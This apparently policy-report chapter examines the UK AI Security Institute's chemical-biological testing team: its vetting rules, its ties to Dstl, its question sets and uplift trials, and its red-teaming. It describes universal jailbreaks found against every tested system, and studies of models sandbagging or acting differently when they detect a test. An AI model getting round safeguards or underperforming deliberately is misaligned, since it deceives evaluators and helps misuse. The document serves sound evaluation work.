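The team needs intelligence on who might misuse a model and what is stopping them. The Institute told applicants for the virologist's job that the team would work more closely with the security services over the following year than it ever had. Officials classify this kind of intelligence mainly because publishing it could reveal how they got it. A group's failure to grow a bacterium, for example, is of little scientific interest, but publishing it might identify an informant.

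The test questions are themselves hazardous, because a good test focuses on the steps where real attempts fail, and its marking scheme gives the correct answers. Publishing the questions and answers would also spoil the test, because developers might train later models on them, deliberately or by accident.

The team also sees models before release, and a developer will want to keep an unreleased model's abilities, weaknesses and launch date from competitors. If testers find a way around the safeguards, the team and the developer both have reason to keep it secret until the developer has fixed it.

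The state classifies only some of this material, and vetting controls who may read that part. The company's secrets are commercial, and it can release them whenever it likes. Any responsible biologist takes care over dangerous details, for instance by leaving a step out of a published method, and needs no clearance to do so. Biology has no equivalent of American nuclear secrecy law, under which some information is restricted from the moment anyone produces it. A British official has to decide that a set of test questions is SECRET, and until then it may be dangerous but unclassified.

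The Institute makes roughly this distinction in the virologist's notice, where it mentions the dual-use sensitivity of the whole field but expects classified constraints only "where needed". The distinction matters in practice because a scientist can usually make a hazardous report safe to publish by removing a few details, while a classified report stays closed until the responsible officials agree to release it. A team that classifies every sensitive detail will hide a lot of harmless science, and some of its members may be unable to read the results.

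### What ministers, developers and the public can learn

Suppose the team finds that an unreleased model reliably corrects a mistake that ruins most novices' attempts to grow a certain bacterium. Suppose also that, according to intelligence reports, a hostile group has been making this mistake for a year. The Institute says it shares findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. It doesn't publish what each of them receives, but we can infer most of this from the rules on access.

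Ministers can learn everything, including the intelligence. They will probably get it as a page or two, because they have little time and no training in microbiology. They therefore depend on the team's policy specialists to say how certain the result is. They can press the developer to delay the release, but defending that decision in public is harder because they cannot mention the group.

The developer's engineers need the prompts, the model's answers and the marks to reproduce the problem and fix it. The team can share these without revealing state secrets, provided that it trusts the recipients to handle hazardous biology. It cannot tell them about the group unless they hold a suitable clearance, and few employees of an American company will have lived in Britain long enough to get a British one. The company therefore learns that its model can correct the mistake, but not why the British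 government is so worried about it. The team can say that this finding is more urgent than the others, and the company has to decide whether to believe the team.

Allied governments have their own vetted officials, so the team may be able to tell them more than it tells the developer. Intelligence from another ally is harder to pass on. British staff who handle such material are subject to specific controls, as *United Kingdom Security Vetting existing clearance holders* notes.

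The public can learn that the team tested the model, what kind of test it used, how the model scored overall and whether the developer then strengthened the safeguards. The public cannot safely learn what the mistake was, and will not hear about the group. Newspaper readers were in a similar position after the Institute's anthrax test. They knew that a safeguard had failed, but not whether the recipe would have worked.

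### The costs of secrecy, and some replies

The residence rule keeps out people whom the team would probably like to hire. A Dutch specialist in protein models who moved to London four years ago is not yet eligible for DV under the newest rule, and neither is a British virologist who has just returned from six years at an American university. Scientists often move abroad for work, and the Institute already struggles to find specialists in biological models. The rule has a practical basis, since UKSV relies heavily on British police, credit and MI5 records, which contain little about someone who has lived elsewhere. Reducing the requirement from ten years to five is therefore a real concession. The Dutch specialist could apply in another year, though not for a post reserved for UK nationals.

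Some eligible people will also decline to discuss their sexual history and debts with an official for a job that pays less than they could earn elsewhere. If the department refuses clearance to an outside applicant, it may not be able to explain why, and the Cabinet Office's policy gives job applicants no right to appeal against a vetting decision.

The Institute's main reply is that it sponsors recruits through vetting, so applicants don't need an existing clearance. This matters a great deal to academics, who rarely have one. But sponsorship cannot shorten the process or help recruits who haven't lived in the UK long enough. People who already have clearance also keep some advantage, because one department can sometimes accept a clearance granted by another, and the job notice for the virologist lists existing clearance as desirable. Over several years, this could increase the proportion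 of the team from defence and intelligence, who may share assumptions that a university microbiologist would question.

Delay is a serious problem for a team that works to the release dates of AI companies. Under the official guidance, applicants should not leave their present job until their clearance comes through. A researcher with three months' notice who waits 95 days for DV would arrive about six months after accepting the job, and by then the developers may well have released new models. Letting people start while the vetting continues would help, and Cabinet Office policy allows it after a risk assessment. The job notice for the virologist appears to follow this approach, since it requires SC for appointment and DV afterwards. Even then, someone who stayed for only a year, the minimum the Institute asked of research engineers in 2024, would lack full access for about a quarter of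 that time.

Secret work also has to be done in particular rooms and on particular computers. The virologist and the senior engineer must be in the London office at least three days a week. That is not much stricter than the department's usual 40–60% of working time, so the notices are weak evidence that secrecy keeps staff in the office. The restrictions probably affect mainly those who use classified material every day, since they cannot take it home.

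Requiring DV of everyone in such a small team lets colleagues discuss freely why a particular test matters, which they cannot do if the virologist has seen the intelligence and the machine learning researcher has not. Still, a mixed arrangement looks better on balance. The people who choose which threats to test need regular access to TOP SECRET material, but those who improve a model's prompts or maintain the test software mostly do not, and SC allows an occasional supervised briefing. The Institute may have good reasons for a single rule, perhaps that more of its work has moved onto classified systems, but it has not given them publicly.

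Outsiders cannot check the team's conclusions, and this is the drawback of secrecy that is hardest to reduce. In ordinary science, a rival laboratory can read the method, repeat the experiment and find mistakes. If the Chem-Bio team keeps a marking scheme secret and the scheme is wrong, only a colleague or a trusted partner is likely to notice. Secrecy can also hide findings that are embarrassing rather than dangerous. A government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain may prefer to raise a problem privately with a developer than to warn the public, although there is no evidence that this has influenced the team.

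Publishing part of the work deals with some of this. The team can describe how it chose its questions, how many there were, how often independent markers agreed and how novices scored on the same tasks, without releasing the questions. It has published some test results. Some of the reasons for secrecy also weaken with time. A developer has much less to protect once its model is on sale, and a method of defeating a safeguard is less dangerous once the company has blocked it, so the team could publish more a few months after a release than on the day. But the questions may stay hazardous for years, and without them an outside biologist can't tell whether the test covered the hard steps of making a weapon or only the easy ones.

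Outside review could also help. The public knows how slow UKSV was in 2022 because independent auditors obtained and published the figures. Ministers now offer only assurances. The Institute could sponsor a few outside virologists and machine learning researchers for clearance, show them the questions, marking schemes and relevant intelligence, and let them publish a short opinion on whether its conclusions were sound. This would not satisfy people who distrust anyone the government has vetted. They would have a point, since the department would be choosing its own critics, but a cleared outside virologist could still spot a bad marking scheme.

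## How the British team works with defence, cyber and health authorities

The Chem-Bio team has about twenty people, too few to hold all the expertise its judgements need. Other parts of the British state have studied biological weapons, epidemics and computer security for much longer. In a letter of 24 February 2025 to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that experts at the newly renamed Institute "collaborate closely" with one of these bodies, Dstl, to assess "the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI". In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) said that the Institute "will partner" with Dstl. The joint work may have been quite new at the time, though the difference in tense could also be an accident of drafting.

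### Who knows what

Dstl knows the most about weapons. Its hazard assessment staff study existing and emerging biological threats, including the materials and the means of delivering them, and their findings feed into intelligence assessments, according to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023). Academic virologists rarely have reason to study delivery, but a pathogen is not a usable weapon without a way to spread it. Dstl also leads a consortium of ten laboratories that works on telling natural outbreaks from accidents and attacks, according to the *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), the first of two progress reports on the strategy.

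The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ. Kyle called it the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI". This probably means that the NCSC advises on protecting AI systems from attack and on how attackers might use AI for hacking, rather than on the Chem-Bio team's work. It could tell the team how easily a thief might copy an unreleased model, but it has no special knowledge of pathogens.

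The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) mainly advises government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors on physical and personnel security, so it would know how a laboratory should guard dangerous samples and notice an employee who might steal them. This is relevant to AI because a person who gets instructions from a chatbot still needs the biological material.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) and the Animal and Plant Health Agency know how diseases spread and how quickly the country could detect and contain one. UKHSA has also set up AI tools to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to humans, according to the UK Government's second progress report (2026) on the *UK Biological Security Strategy*. These predictions could help a health agency prepare for a strain or help an attacker choose one. The staff who work with these tools probably have skills close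 to the one AISI has found hardest to hire for.

The team also needs to know who wants a biological weapon and what they lack. The most likely source of this information is the Joint Intelligence Organisation in the Cabinet Office. It combines secret intelligence, diplomatic reporting and open sources, and covers emerging technology and health security, according to the College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community* (2025).

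### No technical authority for biological security

Britain has three national technical authorities, none of them for biology. In April 2026 NPSA listed them as itself, the NCSC and UK NACE, which protects the government against eavesdropping. FCDO Services' *UK NACE* also gives the number as three, and describes UK NACE's role as giving expert advice, developing the government's standards, training people and researching new threats.

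This gap is understandable because all three authorities deal with protective security, meaning how an organisation guards its buildings, staff, computers and conversations. A power station needs advice on all of these, but not on how hard it is to make a biological weapon. The government has instead divided work on biological security among departments.

The arrangement made it easier to start the Chem-Bio team, since no existing body could object that AISI was taking over its title. But it also means that no outside body is formally responsible for setting standards for biological tests of AI models, so AISI largely sets its own. If AISI and Dstl disagree about how dangerous a model is, a minister has no designated authority to consult and must choose between scientists from two departments, probably without the training to do so.

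The government could help fix this by giving one of them the title, but only if it also required the holder to consult the other and settle disagreements, because neither can make the judgement alone.

### What AISI and Dstl each contribute

Kyle did not explain how AISI and Dstl divide the work, but their expertise suggests a split, since AISI knows what a model can do and Dstl knows what making a weapon requires.

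Suppose AISI runs a trial in which 10% of novices complete a certain laboratory task using the internet, and 30% complete it with a model's help. AISI can measure this effect well. But suppose a weapon requires one more step, with which the model gives no help. If 90% of people who reach that step succeed, the model raises the overall chance of success from 9% to 27%. If only 1% succeed, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The model triples the chance in both cases, but the first increase would alarm ministers, while the second might justify only monitoring. AISI's trial result is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows how hard the later step is can tell them apart.

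Dstl's specialists, by contrast, may know that most attempts fail at the later step, but they cannot tell from this whether a new model helps with it. To find out, they would need AISI's skill at elicitation.

Dstl and AISI need to work together from the beginning. Dstl should help choose the tasks, because AISI could otherwise spend months testing a step that hardly matters. Dstl should then see the results and explain what they mean for a whole attempt. If a Dstl specialist reads only the finished report, the model may already be on sale by the time they can point out that AISI tested the wrong step.

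The real division of work is less clear-cut than in the example, and nobody has figures that exact. AISI employs its own biosecurity experts, who can already tell many of the hard steps from the easy ones. This overlap is useful because someone on the team has to understand Dstl's advice. Dstl also probably knows more about trained scientists with good equipment than about amateurs. A step that is trivial for a professional may defeat a novice, and AISI's behavioural scientists are better placed to find that out.

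Much of what Dstl could tell AISI is probably classified, which may be one reason the Institute now asks for Developed Vetting across the team.

### The team's place in the Biological Security Strategy

The government published its Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, the month Hogarth joined the Taskforce. The strategy aims to make the country resilient by 2030 to all biological threats, from crop pests to deliberate attacks. It sets fifteen outcomes, most with a single lead department. It lists virology, bacteriology and AI among the fields where the country needed more skilled people, and AISI has been recruiting in all three.

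In its 2025 progress report, the UK Government claimed to have established "a standing capability" to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. By calling it "standing", the government committed itself to more than a temporary project. The text does not name the body responsible, but in the PDF edition, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2025), a footnote to the claim links to AISI's website. The government also said it had worked with companies to address risks and develop their own thresholds.

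The 2026 report names AISI but describes less of what it does. In it, the UK Government credits the Institute with the *Frontier Trends Report* of December 2025 and promises a second edition, but does not mention testing models before release. The government also promises to "scope options to legislate", including on dual-use risks from "AI-enabled biological capabilities". That is only a promise to consider a law, and Keir Starmer's government, which made the promise, has since left office. If Parliament did pass a law, it would matter a great deal which body's judgement the law relied on, because officials might have to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous, and a company could challenge them in court.

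Neither report mentions AISI's work with Dstl, so Kyle's letter and statement remain the clearest public evidence of it. The work may still be continuing, because both reports note that national security prevents the government from disclosing some of its work.

In the 2026 report, AISI's work comes under Outcome 5, which aims to make Britain a world leader in "responsible innovation". AISI's own department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, leads on it. The team's work fits at least as well under Outcome 6, which aims to prevent anyone from developing or using biological weapons. The Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, which the trade, foreign and defence departments run jointly, leads on that outcome. Outcome 5 also includes a £45 million fund for engineering biology companies, so the department that hopes the industry will grow also employs the people who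 may find reasons to restrict it. This conflict of interest is fairly mild because the team mostly tests products from American AI companies, although ministers also want those companies to invest in Britain.

### Who is accountable

A minister in the Cabinet Office leads the strategy. When it came out, the lead minister promised a parliamentary committee that he would report to Parliament every year. The first progress report appeared two years later, and the second a year after that. Under the minister, directors general (very senior officials) from the departments meet every quarter, as does a group of chief scientific advisers who specialise in chemical, biological and radiological security. Departments report on their progress twice a year. In 2023, CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies catastrophic risks, and the think tank CLTR jointly welcomed the plans for clearer leadership.

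Quarterly meetings are a sensible way to run a strategy that covers everything from vaccines to border checks, but they suit AI testing less well. AISI works to developers' release dates, and the next meeting could be almost three months away. Officials presumably phone each other between meetings, but this arrangement is fragile because it depends on particular people knowing each other, and members of the team often leave after a year or two.

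Responsibility is also unclear. AISI answers to the Technology Secretary and Dstl to the Defence Secretary, while the Cabinet Office minister answers for the strategy. If the team judged a model to be safe and the model later helped an attacker, each minister could reasonably say that someone else was partly responsible for the mistake. The chief scientific advisers could review such judgements in advance, since their job is to give the lead minister expert advice and assurance, but the government has not said whether they look at AISI's results.

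### Should the team move into an existing authority?

Dstl is the best candidate to host the team. A biologist could ask a weapons specialist down the corridor whether a step was hard, and a single minister would be responsible for both halves of the judgement. The team would be close to suitable laboratories, including one at Porton Down on which the government plans to spend £580 million. It would also leave the department that promotes the biotechnology industry. And it might keep its staff longer, if defence scientists see their jobs as long-term careers rather than temporary postings.

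These are real advantages, but the move would separate the Chem-Bio team from the rest of AISI. Colleagues there test other capabilities of the same models and can share engineers, computing power and methods of getting the best performance out of them. A developer that has given AISI access to an unreleased model would also have to give the defence ministry access, or trust AISI to pass it on. Developers share their models voluntarily, and some might be less willing to share them with a military laboratory.

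Other countries might also misread the work. A defence laboratory that studies in detail how AI could help someone make a biological weapon looks, to outsiders, rather like one that wants to make a weapon. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic was suspicious partly because the applicants planned to work at a military research institute. Britain is a depositary of the treaty banning biological weapons, so it has more reason than most countries to avoid that impression. Dstl already does sensitive defensive research, so this drawback is not decisive, but a civilian institute that publishes some of its results avoids much of it.

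UKHSA and the NCSC are weaker candidates. UKHSA has plenty of biologists, and few would mistake its public health role for a military one, but in the next epidemic it would probably need those biologists for the outbreak while AI companies kept releasing models. The NCSC's title covers cyber security "including AI", but it would have to hire all its virologists.

The NCSC's position also weakens the general argument for using existing authorities. It is the technical authority for cyber security, but AISI has tested models for hacking ability since its early days and, in Kyle's words, is "building on the expertise" of the NCSC. Ministers have therefore kept the testing in one place even where a technical authority already existed. This does not prove that they were right, but it shows that the lack of such an authority for biology is not the only reason the Chem-Bio team is in AISI.

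### Does a separate institute recruit better and move faster?

The Taskforce's history partly supports this claim. The new body had researchers testing unreleased models within about eight months of Hogarth's arrival. An established laboratory with ordinary pay scales and slow recruitment would probably have struggled to move as quickly.

But the Taskforce also had generous funding and direct access to the Prime Minister, which might have helped any body move quickly, so it is hard to say how much of its speed came from being separate. Higher pay does not clearly depend on being separate either, since in principle the government could offer AISI's technical allowance to the same people at Dstl. Being separate probably helps more in attracting researchers who want to publish, or who would not consider working for the defence ministry.

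The claim is also mainly about machine learning researchers. The Taskforce relied on outside partners for much of its biology, while Dstl already employed people who studied biological threats. Starting afresh was probably slower for the biological half of the work.

AISI has since lost some of its advantage in speed because recruits now have to wait for Developed Vetting. Fast testing is also of limited use if interpretation is slow. If AISI finishes its tests in a week and Dstl takes a month to interpret them, ministers get advice in five weeks, perhaps after the model's release.

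On balance, the team should stay in AISI, though the case for keeping it separate was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The government could get much of the benefit of a merger by posting a few Dstl weapons specialists to the team for two or three years at a time, with a guaranteed job to return to. These specialists would help choose the tests and could interpret most results the same day. The United States coordinates more formally, through an interagency taskforce called TRAINS.

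A short written agreement could settle who advises ministers when AISI and Dstl disagree, which secondments would not do. It could, for instance, require them to send ministers one joint assessment that sets out any disagreement. The government should write the agreement soon, because the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent body announced in October 2026, will bring another set of partnerships and perhaps another opinion.

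## What the British team tests, and what the results can support

AISI has no regulatory power, as The Star notes, so it has to persuade each developer to let it test an unreleased model before AISI and Dstl can advise ministers about it. The team then decides which kinds of misuse to worry about, measures what the model can do, attacks its safeguards, weighs the results and advises whoever can act on them.

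### Access and the choice of threat

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is the fullest public account of this work and draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems. Developers give the testers access to a model through an API, which lets the testers send it requests from their own software. Some developers give access before release, or to a version with different safeguards from the public one. But the testers often cannot fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and developers don't tell them how the model was built. Someone who stole a copy of the model could fine-tune it freely, so the team may underestimate what a determined group could get out of it. The results may also no longer apply if the developer changes the model after the test.

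The biosecurity and policy specialists next write a threat model, which describes who might try to make a weapon, what they already have and where they would get stuck. Dstl and the intelligence agencies can help with this. The main mistake to avoid is picking the wrong attacker. Much of the published testing focuses on novices, but all five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved working scientists. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak work at SecureBio, an American non-profit that builds biological tests for AI. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which is a reason to keep testing novices. Even if they are right, a model that is useless to a beginner could still save a trained microbiologist months of work.

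AISI also assesses models against the developers' own risk thresholds. This is practical because a company is more likely to act on a threshold it set itself, but it means the company chooses the standard.

### Question sets

The machine learning researchers and virologists then run the capability evaluation, usually starting with written questions because they are quick and cheap. The team has two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with over 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs, at roughly 61%. On questions about failed biology experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, at a little over 80%. In mid-2025,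 models also began to beat experts at giving advice from photographs, for example of bacterial colonies in a dish.

These comparisons are less alarming than they sound. AISI's expert group consisted of people with PhDs or "equivalent professionals", who could include somebody with four years in biosecurity policy and perhaps no recent laboratory work. Biologists also specialise narrowly, so a good virologist may do badly on a question about bacteria. But specialisation doesn't fully explain the results. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

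A bigger problem is that the testers write the questions, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and recognise wrong answers. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions from SecureBio. Leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices may have used older models, which would explain some of the gap, but they probably also missed many correct answers the models could have given.

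The marking can also mislead, because AISI uses language models to mark many of the answers. If the marker and the tested model contain the same error about biology, the marker will score the wrong answer as correct. AISI says that checking these automatic markers is still a large part of its work on methods.

A low score is more useful than a high one. If skilled testers cannot get good answers out of a model, a novice probably can't either, so the team can reasonably spend its time on something else. A high score only means the team needs to run harder tests.

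Results from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Late in 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The tests covered biology among other subjects, and the published findings named the models. The 2025 trends report names no models, so readers can see how fast the field is moving but not which company's model is the most worrying.

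### Longer tasks and AI agents

An attacker needs a whole plan, and a model that answers single questions well may still write a bad one. The team therefore asks models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and scores them from 1 to 10. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component and would fail. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. The team rightly validated its scoring by having protocols carried out in a real laboratory, but it tested only a selection of them.

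In other tasks, an AI agent works through several stages with web search and scientific software. AISI asked agents to design plasmids, the small circles of DNA that biologists use to put genes into cells. By late 2025, agents could find the necessary sequences in online databases even without being told which ones to look for. They still struggled to finish the design, a weakness that a question set would not have revealed. For example, they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

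Agent tasks can test whether a model produces a good design, but they leave out the physical work, such as keeping cells alive for a fortnight. The results also depend heavily on how well engineers build the software around the model. In AISI's cyber tests, two weeks of concentrated work on an agent's instructions and tools raised its score by nearly ten percentage points with the same model. A biology score could easily be too low by a similar amount, and a company or a clever amateur might later find improvements that the testers missed.

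A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that a model had sandbagged without being told to and found none, though in a few cases a model noticed that it was in a test and behaved differently. This is fairly reassuring about the models of 2025, but the search relied on models reasoning openly about their intentions, so it could miss a model that sandbagged without doing so.

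### Trials with people

The behavioural scientists' trials measure uplift directly. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

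Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 1.18, which corresponds to a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as high. If 50% had succeeded, the same odds ratio would give a rate of 82%, only 1.6 times as high. The effect is large either way, but a minister who hears "4.7 times" will probably overestimate it.

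The study also covers only the written plan. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices using a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The trends report gives no success rates for these studies, though AISI hoped to release more later. The link between heavier use and success is weak evidence by itself that the model helped, because diligent people may both ask more questions and take more care in the laboratory.

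### The largest published laboratory trial

The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from outside government. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, an American non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make such models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

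The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a properly equipped laboratory, with nobody to teach them. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

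Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. These numbers are far too small to show that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory, which is how some readers interpreted them. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

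The trial's results were this uncertain because the work was much harder than anyone expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the trial cannot show that there was no uplift.

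Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it needs some caution because the researchers chose the analysis after they knew that few people had finished, and analysts with several options can unintentionally favour an interesting one. The interval still includes a modest harmful effect. The estimate also applies only to single tasks, and the trial left out obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one continuous project.

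Other results point the same way. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. It also did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55% of the internet group, and finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Nine people are too few to justify ignoring these results. On balance, the trial suggests that the models helped novices a little. It is evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, but it cannot confirm or rule out effects between those sizes.

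The study also cannot settle much about newer models. Participants mostly used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models of that time, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. People may also have become better at using chatbots since then. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of sick-looking cells is often the quickest way to ask what is wrong with them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

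### What the transcripts add

The trial didn't show why the AI group didn't do better. Better models could change the result a lot if novices failed because the AI gave them bad advice, but might change little if they failed because they were clumsy at the bench.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked into this with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on DNA assembly, the only task in which the AI group had a lower success rate than the internet group. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection of 17 and a suitable way to join them. This step needs no manual skill, so a good model ought to help with it.

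In the AI group, 60 people requested materials and 12 made the correct product. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials, so 44 seemed to have failed at the manual work, and its success rate was 21%. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the manual work could be as high as 41%.

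If a better model had put all 60 people on the right path and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right path may also have been more careful workers. We would also need to know how often the internet group made the same mistakes before calling the difference uplift.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written requests. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but only another trial can measure whether better answers to the old questions lead to more successes in a laboratory. The 5.2% and 6.6% figures are not evidence that current models are safe.

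### Testing the safeguards

A capable model is less dangerous if it reliably refuses to help, so a separate group of AISI researchers, the red team, tests the safeguards by posing as attackers. They look for a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for many harmful requests, and have found one for every system they have tested. The answers they extract are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so a jailbroken model is still useful to an attacker.

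AISI measures how long an expert takes to defeat a model's biological safeguards. For one model, it took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method. For another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new method. That is a real improvement, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. But the seven hours is the time needed to find an attack for the first time. Once somebody posts the method online, the next person may need only a few minutes, as happened with the first model. It therefore matters just as much how quickly the company notices and blocks known attacks.

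The seven-hour figure also can't be generalised to other models. AISI found that simple, widely available attacks still work on some recent systems, and that developers often build stronger safeguards for biology than for other subjects. Even within one subject, a model may refuse most dangerous requests but answer a few directly. More capable models aren't reliably more resistant to attack either, since AISI found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. AISI thinks the rest depends mainly on how much effort the company puts into its defences.

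In safeguard testing, a red team scores a success when the model complies. AISI warns that this doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The Institute's anthrax demonstration had the same limitation. A jailbreak matters most when a virologist has also found that the model's unrestricted answers would help, so safeguard tests and expert assessments of those answers need to cover the same tasks.

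### Why biological AI models need different tests

Most of these methods fail on specialised biological models. A model that designs proteins takes a sequence or structure and returns another one, so a tester cannot ask it to explain a failed experiment or check whether it refuses to. Even a virologist often cannot tell by reading a sequence whether the molecule will work.

The most direct way to test a designed molecule is to make it and see what it does. In the Stanford work on designing viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. An assessor would also want to know how many failed, because an attacker would have to make and test those as well. Researchers can do this experiment safely with viruses that kill bacteria, but making a suspected toxin or human pathogen could create the danger the team wants to prevent. The AI Security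 Institute therefore plans to rely largely on published experiments and expert review, although past experiments are a poor guide to a design unlike anything made before.

A biological model's size is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A chatbot's general ability grows fairly predictably with the computing power used to train it, so a team can guess which new releases deserve attention. But a fairly small biological model can be dangerous if somebody trains it on the right data, so the team has to follow many academic projects as well as the few big companies.

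A chatbot's safeguards can check requests for signs of bad intent, but a protein sequence contains none. Developers of biological AI tools can instead keep a tool private or leave dangerous data out of its training. AISI's Chem-Bio team published studies of both approaches on 26 October 2026.

The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, an evaluation the team built with SecureBio. It tests whether AI coding agents can recreate a biological AI tool from limited public information. Some developers publish a paper about their tool but withhold the code, data or details of the method, partly to prevent misuse. If agents can recreate the tool anyway, withholding the code protects much less than its developer hopes.

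The second study looked at protein models that anyone can download. AISI found that removing dangerous data before training was effective and did little damage to the model's other abilities, but the effect did not necessarily last through fine-tuning. The method might stop a casual user, but a skilled group with its own data could put back what the developer had taken out. A team can therefore count the filter as strong protection if it worries mainly about amateurs, but not if it worries about state laboratories.

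### From results to advice

The team's specialists, with help from Dstl, then have to judge the results as a whole, and there is no formula for combining them. Reasonable specialists could disagree about how worried to be about a model that beats experts at answering questions, fails to finish an agent task and resists attack for seven hours.

A team can run a question set in days, but the trial by Hong and colleagues began in June 2025 and its results came out the following February. No developer will wait eight months, so the team has to judge a new model from quick tests, using trials of older models to guess how far a high score will translate into success in the lab. That guess gets worse as models improve. The transcript analysis partly helps, because researchers can see which mistakes held novices back and then check within days whether a new model still makes them. AISI could do the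 same with records from its own trials.

The policy specialists write the advice, and they can most easily mislead by leaving out the uncertainty. "AI gave novices no significant advantage" and "AI probably gave novices a modest advantage" both fairly describe Hong's trial, but a minister could draw opposite conclusions from them. A better sentence would give the best estimate, the range and the age of the models.

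Before the trends report, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so there is little public record of what developers did with them. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times, in the report that The Star carried, that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back, and that "they actually strengthen their system with us". He gave no biological example, but OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI's reports on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 had led to engineering fixes. Both AISI and OpenAI benefit from saying that the arrangement works, but OpenAI's claim is credible because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product.

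AISI's own contribution is harder to measure. The UK government presents the Institute's work with companies alongside the improvement in safeguards, and the rise from ten minutes to seven hours is encouraging. But AISI itself attributes the progress to extra layers of protection that several companies added. Those companies also employ their own testers and outside firms, who might have found the same weaknesses a few weeks later. A developer could settle this for particular cases by publishing, after the repair, which weakness AISI reported, what the company changed and how long the next attack took.

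## The American evaluation centre and its interagency taskforce

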